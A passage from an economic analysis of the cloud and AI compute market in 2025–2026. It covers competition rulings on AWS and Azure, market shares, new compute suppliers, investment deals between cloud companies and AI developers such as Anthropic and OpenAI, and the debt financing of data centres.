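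Both companies rejected the findings. Microsoft pointed to record investment and fast change as signs of healthy competition. But the European Commission later cited investment by the same two companies, which "seem to have significantly outpaced" their competitors, as a reason to regulate them.

Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing* reports that the group also found that Microsoft had "significant market power" in some of its software, and that Microsoft's licensing made AWS and Google less competitive. AWS is therefore one of the two dominant companies but is also harmed by the other. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the large clouds are a bloc that keeps outsiders away.

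The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it write rules for each. On 31 March 2026 the CMA declined to open those cases for the time being. The law firm Macfarlanes calls the decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. AWS and Microsoft had announced their own changes to give British customers more choice, and in October the CMA said further steps were possible.

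The CMA opened a case on Microsoft's business software instead, and on 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area. The case covers Windows, Office, the AI assistant Copilot and the cloud licences that the earlier inquiry criticised, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. A final decision is due in February 2027. The most advanced British case is therefore about Microsoft's older software, and a ruling against Microsoft would reveal little about why it builds data centres.

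### The European and American cases

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. A platform normally qualifies by size, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, no cloud had qualified this way because clouds sell mostly through contracts with companies, and nobody can easily count the individual users behind a contract.

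In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened two investigations that did not depend on those numbers. On 8 December 2026 it named AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers. It found that they had led the market for nearly two decades and that their proprietary features made it hard for users to leave. It added that their large investments in AI services reinforce both their lead and the difficulty of leaving.

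The two companies have until June 2027 to comply, and a breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide annual sales. They must let customers transfer data continuously and in real time, and let users switch between software services that run on their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the act's other rules were written with clouds in mind. A third investigation, into whether the act suits clouds, is still under way. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

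The Commission had to show that AWS and Azure hold an entrenched position that matters to other businesses, but not that they overcharge or that they invested in order to entrench themselves. The statement about AI investment is therefore a claim about the investment's effect, and it could be true even if the companies build only to meet demand.

Since September 2025, another European law, the Data Act, has given customers of every cloud provider the right to switch after at most two months' notice. Providers may charge customers for their own costs of the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that date. The ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and providers may still recover their costs when a customer uses two clouds side by side. In the example above, the ban would save the business at most $100,000 of its $3.8 million. GeekRadar's *The EU names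 AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) likewise describes moving an application as the hard part.

In the United States, news outlets reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud business, software licences and AI. Complaints about Microsoft's licences have therefore reached a third authority, but the FTC conducts such investigations in private, so this one provides no figures or findings to compare with the British ones.

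### Market shares

AWS has about 28% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, a combined 63%, according to figures Kirkwood cites. In 2022 the research firm Synergy put AWS at about a third and the three together at around 65%. Several years of record investment have not yet raised their combined share, though much of the capacity they have paid for has not opened yet.

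The companies' own sales show how their positions have changed over the past year.

| Cloud business | Share of the three companies' cloud sales, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Share of the year's growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 47% | 42% | 33% |
| Azure | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Google Cloud | 21% | 28% | 40% |

Google Cloud was by far the smallest of the three at the start of the year, yet it accounted for the largest share of the growth. If AI mainly helped the provider that already had the most customers, AWS should have kept its share. The comparison makes Google's cloud business look stronger than it is, because its sales include office software and TPU systems. It also doesn't show that customers left AWS, since Google's growth probably came mostly from new work.

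How concentrated the market looks depends on how it is defined, as it did for Alcoa. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The three leaders contribute about 1,420 to the world total, which would be about 1,560 if ten equal companies shared the rest of the market. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In Britain, AWS and Microsoft alone would contribute 2,450 if they split the CMA's upper figure evenly. A British hospital that wants its records to stay in the country has fewer choices than an AI developer that can train a model anywhere with enough electricity.

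European providers had 15% of the European market in 2024, while the big American companies had 65%. Local suppliers have thus gained little from customers' worries about depending on foreign companies.

### Whether newcomers can stand alone

CoreWeave's sales rose more than twentyfold, from $229 million in 2023 to about $5.1 billion in 2025. That was only about 4% of AWS's sales, but the growth shows that newcomers can enter the market. Oracle, an old software company that came late to cloud infrastructure, sold about $10 billion of it in the year to May 2025. In September 2025 it forecast $144 billion for the year to May 2030, though the forecast depended heavily on one customer, OpenAI.

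CoreWeave also depended on one customer, Microsoft, for 62% of its revenue in 2024. A hyperscaler that buys capacity from a neocloud is hardly trying to drive it out of business, which counts against entry deterrence. But the arrangement may leave the neocloud as a subcontractor. Suppose it rents a chip to Microsoft for $3 an hour and Microsoft rents it to a bank for $4. The bank's data, permissions and discount agreement are all with Microsoft. Once its own data centre opens, Microsoft can let the neocloud's contract lapse and keep the bank as a customer. The neocloud then has to find another customer for a used chip, perhaps just as other suppliers' new capacity comes on the market.

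On 1 July 2026, investors showed how seriously they take this danger when Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell spare compute to outsiders. CoreWeave's shares fell 10.8% and those of Nebius, another neocloud, fell 12.4%, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Meta was an important customer of both companies and might now become a competitor as well. The falls don't show whether investors feared losing Meta as a customer or facing it as a competitor, so they are poor evidence that investors expect large companies to drive neoclouds out on purpose.

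Customers still sign with new suppliers. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* that Meta agreed in June to buy about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power from Crusoe, a young data-centre company, at sites in Texas and Missouri. Supply on that scale is evidence that established companies have not already taken every good site and power connection.

SpaceX may be a stronger entrant than any neocloud. Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year, equal to about 8% of AWS's current annual sales, and the money goes directly to SpaceX as the data centre's owner. Elon Musk's xAI originally built Colossus to train its own models. A company that built compute for its own use already has the buildings, chips and power, so it can start renting them out without first persuading lenders that it will find customers. It can also stop when it needs the chips itself,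 which makes it a less reliable supplier and a less permanent threat to the clouds.

Google and Amazon have entered the AI chip market with their own chips. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through AWS and described them in late 2025 as a business worth several billion dollars a year. Google goes further by selling whole TPU systems, and buyers don't have to keep any data with Google. A company that mainly wanted customers to depend on its cloud would have good reason not to offer this. Buyers may still come to depend on Google, because moving software tuned for TPUs to Nvidia's chips takes work, but Google would then be challenging Nvidia's position in hardware rather than protecting its own in cloud computing.

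Newcomers have thus had most success selling large blocks of compute to a few buyers who know exactly what they want. There is much less evidence that they are winning the customers the CMA is concerned about, ordinary businesses that buy databases, security and office software along with their computing.

### Meta without a cloud business

Meta spends on a similar scale to the cloud companies but has had no cloud customers to lock in. In July 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that it was considering selling compute (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). A week later Anthropic was in early talks to lease $10 billion of compute from Meta.

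On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (29 July 2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta was getting many offers for its compute at a "significant premium" over what it had paid. Selling compute directly was still only a possibility. He expected much higher margins from "selling intelligence", meaning AI models and the products built on them, and said it would be foolish to sell all the compute for a quick profit. Meta had already begun selling outside developers access to its Muse Spark model.

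Meta was also buying capacity from others, which is evidence against the bubble reading that it had more chips than it could use. When an analyst on the call asked why it would both buy and sell, Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute" for all the demand. If the offers were real, Meta could have sold capacity at a profit in July 2026, so what it had built by then was not yet surplus in any ordinary sense.

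The offers also raise the return that Meta needs from its own products. If it paid $100 for some compute and could resell it for $130, using that compute itself means giving up $130. Meta keeps most of its compute, so its managers must expect more than that from advertising, AI assistants and future models. Outsiders can't check that expectation, and if Meta is too optimistic, it is probably about these returns. Investors seem to have doubted them and thought the chips would be worth more if other companies used them, since Meta's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the Bloomberg report.

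The return from advertising is easier to judge. Meta reported that better models for choosing advertisements had raised clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. Its advertising brings in about $238 billion a year, so an 11% increase after costs would cover the $27 billion a year that it has to earn on its 2026 spending. That is possible, but clicks and conversions don't turn into revenue one for one, and Meta chose which results to report. In the third quarter, its revenue grew 26%, its costs grew 68%, and its operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, according to Meta (2026). Legal settlements account for some of the fall.

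Meta also has reasons beyond advertising to invest in computing power. Zuckerberg said that a substantial amount of the compute goes towards training models so that Meta can be "a leading lab", which is consistent with a race among AI developers. Susan Li, the finance chief, was more cautious, saying that Meta's 3.6 billion users would make its AI products valuable even if its models were not among the best, and that the best models would open further markets. If she is right, Meta could use much of what it has built even without a leading model.

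Li also said that for 2028 and later, Meta is building data centres and networks now but will decide later how many servers to put in them. Servers are the largest part of the cost, so waiting to commit to them makes for a weak threat to rivals in the Spence–Dixit model, but it is sensible for a company unsure of future demand. The buildings and power connections still take sites that a rival might have wanted.

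If Meta starts selling compute, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud will face another large competitor with enough cash to challenge them, which would make it harder for any of them to keep prices high. The option to sell compute is also worth less to Meta than it looks, because Meta is most likely to use it when its own AI products disappoint. Other companies' AI products would probably be disappointing at the same time, and the offers to buy compute at a premium would be gone.

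### Lock-in as a reason to build

The British and European findings are good evidence that ordinary cloud customers are locked in, but much weaker evidence of why cloud providers are now spending so much. Neither authority had to establish a motive. Lock-in also existed long before the boom and has hardly changed, so it can't by itself explain why spending has risen several times over since 2022. AI could have made captive customers more valuable, for example if businesses that add AI agents spend more with the same provider. In that case, both lock-in and new demand would help explain the increase.

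Comparing Meta with Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft gives a rough estimate of how much customer lock-in adds to spending. Gerut reports that Meta's third-quarter capex nearly doubled in a year. It rose 80%, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion, while the other three companies' combined capex rose about 85%. If their capex had grown only as fast as Meta's, they would have spent about $5 billion less in the quarter, or 3% of their total. Their captive customers therefore seem to have added little to the pace of building.

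That 3% is probably too low, because Meta may have strategic motives in advertising and AI. The comparison also covers only growth, and lock-in may already have raised the cloud companies' spending in 2025. Still, it is hard to argue that control over cloud customers is the main reason for the increase, since Meta has no cloud customers and has raised its budget almost as quickly.

Microsoft's decision to give freed-up capacity to Foundry could be a sign that it is seeking control, because businesses that build AI into their own systems there find it harder to leave. But the best models were selling for more than Microsoft had expected, so it could have made the same choice for the immediate profit.

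The new European rules will provide a better test. Switching charges end in January 2027, and AWS and Azure have to follow the DMA from June. If they build data centres mainly to hold on to customers, they should cut their plans more in Europe, where customers will be able to leave more easily, than in America. Expensive electricity could also cause deeper cuts in Europe, so Google's European plans are a better comparison than AWS's and Azure's American ones. Google faces the same electricity prices and ban on switching charges, but its cloud is not a gatekeeper under the DMA.

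## Deals between cloud companies and AI developers

Some of the companies that sell computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic also own shares in them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. Critics call this circular financing. If the investment only returns to the cloud companies as sales, their revenue and order backlogs overstate demand. But the deals could also tie the leading AI developers to a few suppliers, as would be expected if the investment is a bid for control of computing power.

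### One deal in small numbers

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 for a tenth of an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy $10 of compute from it in each of the next three years. The cloud company adds $30 to its backlog when they sign, before it has delivered anything. *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue* (Sean, 2026) distinguishes such a promise from deferred revenue, which is money a cloud company has billed or collected before providing the service. The promise becomes revenue only as the cloud company delivers the compute, so $10 moves from backlog to revenue each year.

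The developer's sales determine how much of that revenue comes from outside demand. In the table, the developer's only cost is compute and its only investor is the cloud company.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **If the developer's sales grow** | | | | |
| It pays from its customers' money | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| It pays from the cloud company's $10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
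| Cloud company's revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **If the developer's sales stay at $6** | | | | |
| It pays from its customers' money | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| It pays from the cloud company's $10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Cloud company's revenue | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |

If the developer's sales grow, only $5 of the cloud company's $30 is its own money coming back. If they stay flat, all $10 comes back and the developer still can't pay the last $2. The cloud company reports the same revenue for the first two years in both cases, so an investor who looks only at that revenue can't tell them apart until the developer runs out of money.

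A cloud company has to supply compute in return for the investment money that an AI developer spends with it. If the company invests $10 and the developer spends all of it on compute that costs $7 to provide, the company has in effect paid $7 for its stake.

The stake also changes in value. If new investors buy shares at a price that values the developer at $300, the cloud company's tenth rises from $10 to $30 (ignoring the new shares), and it gains $20 on paper without selling any more compute. If the developer's value falls to $50, the cloud company loses $5 on the stake, probably just when it starts to doubt that the developer will pay for the rest of the backlog.

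If a pension fund had supplied the $10 instead, none of the cloud company's revenue would be its own money coming back, but up to $10 of it would still depend on investors' hopes rather than on sales to users. For the bubble explanation, whether the money comes from investors matters more than whether those investors are also suppliers.

### The main deals in late 2026

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by October 2025, when OpenAI's reorganisation left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, though the partnership has become less exclusive, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026).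 OpenAI still owed about a quarter of that, $6.0 billion, at the end of the year. In the next three months, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

Amazon lent Anthropic $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the notes as now converting to nonvoting shares. Amazon invested another $5 billion in April 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more if the companies reach certain milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's financing includes a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers more compute.

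Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) notes that $15 billion of Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising round came from investments that large cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon.

These stakes have grown in value on paper. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the loss came from the rising value of notes that convert into its shares. As the shares became more valuable, Anthropic owed the noteholders more. The noteholders made a matching gain on paper, and neither figure measures demand for AI.

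Chipmakers also fund their customers. In November 2025 Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure compute. Microsoft supplies that compute with Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's money can return to it through Microsoft. Two months earlier Nvidia had announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, though the plan was a letter of intent, not a binding contract. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, discounted its chips for OpenAI at its shareholders' expense by giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises.

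A supplier can also support a customer without giving it cash. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, would sell chips through the deal. It would also cover some of the losses of lenders holding the safest part of the debt if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

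### What Anthropic has promised to buy

The prospectus Anthropic wrote to sell shares to the public gives the most detailed account of a developer's commitments. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft, lists commitments of at least $518 billion across six partners. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of this spending or must pay it whether or not it uses the compute.

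| Partner | Amount in the September draft ($bn) | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely not |
| Google | at least 111.1 | No; it pays the difference if it buys less |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | No; similar terms |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | at least 31.4 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | over 20 | – |

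Later versions of the prospectus give much higher figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by 2 November the minimums had risen to $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts all purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion as of 10 November. This count is broader than the $518 billion and includes contracts Anthropic signed in the autumn. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

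Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the compute payments due over the next twelve months.

### Whether the money only goes round

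In the small example, no more than the supplier's $10 could come back to it. The same limit applies to the real deals.

| Supplier and developer | Most the supplier has promised to put in ($bn) | Purchases the developer has promised ($bn) | Funding as a share of purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 33 | at least 110 | up to 30% |
| AMD and Anthropic | 5 | over 20 | up to 25% |
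| Microsoft and Anthropic | 5 | at least 44.9 | up to 11% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | about 13 | 250 | about 5% |

So at least 70% of each total has to come from someone other than the supplier. The comparison makes the deals look somewhat better than they are, because a supplier's money tends to arrive early while the purchases are spread over many years. In the example with growing sales, the cloud company's own money was a sixth of its revenue over three years but two fifths in the first year. How the developers pay their bills today is therefore a better test.

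Anthropic pays for computing power mostly from sales. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised about $141 billion by the autumn of 2026 and still held $131 billion. It can therefore have used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, while its compute bill for the second and third quarters alone was over $15 billion. Its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of the money its suppliers invested is still in the bank, so little of it has gone back to them as payment.

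More than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, Rijo reports, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. Some of this revenue still comes from Anthropic's suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Anthropic's models themselves.

Cloud companies also resell AI developers' models, which makes the developers' revenue hard to compare. When a business spends a dollar on Anthropic's models through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the partner's share as a cost. For the same sale of its own models, OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

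OpenAI looks more dependent on investors than Anthropic. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of September. That is about $12.5 billion a quarter, and the $10 billion that Microsoft booked from OpenAI would be 80% of it. OpenAI also has to pay Oracle, other suppliers and its staff. OpenAI counts its revenue narrowly, which makes the ratio look worse than Anthropic's, and Microsoft's figure includes a share of OpenAI's sales as well as payment for compute. Even so, it is hard to see how customers alone could be covering OpenAI's costs.

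### Promises that run ahead of sales

The claim that the money only circulates is therefore wrong for Anthropic and at best partly right for OpenAI. A more serious argument for a bubble is that future revenue may not cover what AI developers have promised to spend. Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers about $900 billion, but as of June its customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion from it, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can stop with little or no notice.

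Anthropic's payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter it spent 58% of its revenue on compute. To keep to that share, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times the present rate. That is conceivable for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, but its customers have signed contracts for very little of it. Google and Amazon count Anthropic's commitments as firm backlog, even though the money has to come from those customers.

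Anthropic is also spending a larger share of its revenue on compute. It earned a little over $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. Much of the change came from $5.0 billion of compute that it rented on short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than long ones. The high price is evidence that compute was scarce in the summer of 2026, and it gives developers a reason to sign ten-year contracts even if no supplier presses them to.

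Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If those forecasts were sound, growth would have about a one-in-ten chance of being too slow to support the plan. Outsiders can't check the forecasts, and the commitments have grown a great deal since then. Amodei also said that a developer with too little compute would lose customers to competitors. This gives each developer a reason to buy more than a cautious forecast of the whole market would justify, because each can hope to win the others' customers.

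### How much of the demand comes from two companies

The contracts support Zitron's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a disproportionate share of demand. Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, quotes a May 2026 report by The Information that the two developers account for more than half of the $2 trillion backlog at the major cloud providers. Rough estimates of their share at individual providers range from 43% at Google to 54% at Oracle, where OpenAI accounts for the entire 54%.

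Anthropic's prospectus allows a partial check. The backlog figures are for the end of September and come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

| Cloud company | Backlog ($bn) | Anthropic's minimum ($bn) | Anthropic's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | 560.8 | 121.3 | 22% |
| AWS | about 578 | 110.0 | 19% |
| Microsoft (all business customers) | 677 | 44.9 | 7% |

Google's figure is the least certain. Anthropic has also arranged to use more TPU compute between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion, which Anthropic's table of obligations omits. If Google's backlog includes all of that, Anthropic's share could be as high as 48%. At Microsoft, OpenAI's $250 billion would add as much as 37 percentage points, minus whatever OpenAI has already used. "Over half" is therefore plausible for the industry, but it depends on how firm a commitment must be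 to count.

*Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) reports Oracle's backlog at $664 billion, which brings the total for the four cloud companies to about $2.5 trillion. If half of that belongs to OpenAI and Anthropic, other customers have signed for over $1.2 trillion. *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) argues against fears of a bubble on these grounds, pointing to the cloud companies' "broad and diverse customer set". But the size of the remainder doesn't prove that demand for AI is large, because Microsoft's backlog includes office software and all the cloud companies sell ordinary storage and databases.

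The cloud companies' current sales depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic than their backlogs do. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, and OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion. If Anthropic had paid its whole bill to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, the two amounts together would have made up 18% of the three clouds' revenue. This estimate leaves out OpenAI's payments to Amazon and Google, but it also includes Anthropic's payments to SpaceX and others.

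The two companies account for a much larger share of revenue from AI alone. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings which found that about 70% of its AI revenue came from OpenAI. If so, all other customers paid Microsoft only about $10 billion for AI in the year to June, which is small compared with a capital budget of about $170 billion a year. However, the analyst had to guess how much revenue came from AI rather than ordinary cloud services.

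Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI compute. It estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and that Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the total, and their AI laboratories may use less than half of that. The rest serves cloud customers and other internal purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

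Zitron is therefore right about new contracts and probably about Microsoft's AI sales, but he would be wrong to conclude that few others use the hardware. Much of the other demand comes from the hyperscalers' own products, and outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue it brings in.

### Whether the deals tie developers to a cloud

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Using the companies' internal documents, the staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue, some rights of consultation and control, and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, and the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that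 such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West argued in the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that AI developers' need for scarce compute gives the few companies that supply it power over the whole industry. Asad Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, also sees control of compute by a few companies as a threat to competition in AI.

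Anthropic describes similar dangers in its prospectus. Its cloud suppliers build competing models, so they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they may learn things about its business that help them compete. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that any supplier has done these things.

Cloud deals have become less exclusive since the FTC's study. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in the month the study came out, but kept a right of first refusal until October 2025. Anthropic now buys from all three large cloud companies and from SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together accounted for only about 31% of Anthropic's commitments as of 2 November. Anthropic has written software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

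Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres. Outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the equipment under five-year agreements worth $125.2 billion, according to Forlini. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the research firm Synergy now ranks both Anthropic and SpaceX among the ten largest providers of cloud infrastructure services. Any attempt by cloud companies to keep Anthropic dependent on them by investing in it has had little success.

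Anthropic is less independent than this list of suppliers suggests. Its largest commitment in the September draft was for equipment leases with Broadcom, probably mostly for Google's TPUs. By putting leased TPUs in its own buildings, Anthropic can stop using Google's data centres, but it will still depend on Google's chips.

Spending commitments bind a developer to a cloud company more tightly than the technical difficulty of switching does. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move off SpaceX's compute would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. Anthropic could pay that from one quarter's revenue, whereas ordinary cloud customers may take years to recover the cost of switching. But if Anthropic moved work away from Google, it would still owe Google minimum payments until 2033. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year over the contracts, which is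 roughly half of the compute payments due in the next twelve months, and other suppliers can compete for the rest.

A cloud company that builds several data centres for one customer would be reckless not to require a minimum purchase, even in a perfectly competitive market, so the requirement doesn't prove that the company wants control. A ban on buying from rivals would be better evidence, but Microsoft has dropped the best-known ban of this kind.

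The stakes give the cloud companies little formal control either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Any influence Amazon or Google has over Anthropic must come mainly from supplying its compute and selling its models.

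These deals may threaten smaller developers more than they threaten Anthropic. When OpenAI and Anthropic reserve compute for ten years, less is left for newcomers, who then have to pay the higher short-term price. Because the deals benefit the two large developers as well as the cloud companies, this looks more like a race among developers than a plan by the cloud companies to dominate them.

### Who depends on whom

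Anthropic would earn almost nothing without its cloud suppliers, but each of the large cloud companies could survive losing its business. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current sales. Its minimum spending with Google averages $16.5 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's current sales. OpenAI matters more to Microsoft, but Microsoft would keep almost 90% of its revenue without it.

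Oracle and the newer suppliers are far more exposed to AI developers. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that AI developers' commitments to Nscale, a young data-centre company, equal 3,133 times its annual revenue. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion, not the $70 billion investors had heard. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. The gap between the two revenue figures came largely from a difference in definition. One day's prices can't establish a cause, but the companies that depend more on OpenAI had the larger falls.

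Bargaining power also changes with the market. During a shortage, a cloud company could rent the chips Anthropic rents to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their contract with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft order that Microsoft has failed to deliver, and Microsoft has already had late deliveries from outside suppliers. In a glut, a developer could normally demand lower prices, but the minimum commitments prevent that and so shift much of the risk of a glut from the clouds to Anthropic.

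They do so only as long as Anthropic can pay. If its revenue stopped growing today and its other costs stayed the same, it would have about $45 billion a year left for compute. Assuming it sold no new shares and its payments after the first year were spread evenly, its cash and short-term investments would cover the shortfall until about early 2029. A failure at that point could spread to its suppliers, as in the BIS model of linked firms. The cloud companies could accept less than Anthropic had promised or lend it the money to pay them, in which case a much larger part of their revenue would come from their own money.

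## Borrowing, share prices and executives' stated reasons

For years the largest technology companies paid for their data centres with their own cash and carried less debt than most American companies. In 2026 they became some of the world's biggest borrowers. Lenders can refuse to fund a project or charge more for the loan, so their terms are evidence of what they expect from AI, much as share prices are for shareholders' expectations.

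### From cash flow to debt

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin the BIS published in January, described the start of this change. Capex at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had outgrown their free cash flow. Selling new shares to pay for buildings is slow and expensive, so the companies turned to bonds, leases and loans. Private credit, which investment funds lend directly to companies, grew especially fast. These loans to AI-related companies rose from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. That figure covers every company that the data provider PitchBook lists under AI, big data or cloud technology, so some of the money went to software firms that don't build data centres.

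The sums for 2026 are much larger, but they depend on what is counted. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists the bonds each company has issued. *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (金融界, 2026) also includes the developers that build data centres for others. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the broadest measure, which comes from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank.

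| What the figure counts | Issued in 2026 ($bn) |
| --- | --- |
| Bonds of Amazon (99), Alphabet (80), Meta (25) and Oracle (25) | about 229 |
| Bonds of cloud companies and data-centre developers, to late October | almost 368 |
| Debt tied to advanced computing, to October (the Fed's measure) | over 680 |

The Fed's figure for the whole of 2023 was $130 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that even the broadest measure leaves out some private placements. Microsoft has issued no bonds this year, although its capital spending is close to Alphabet's, so a company can take part in the boom without borrowing.

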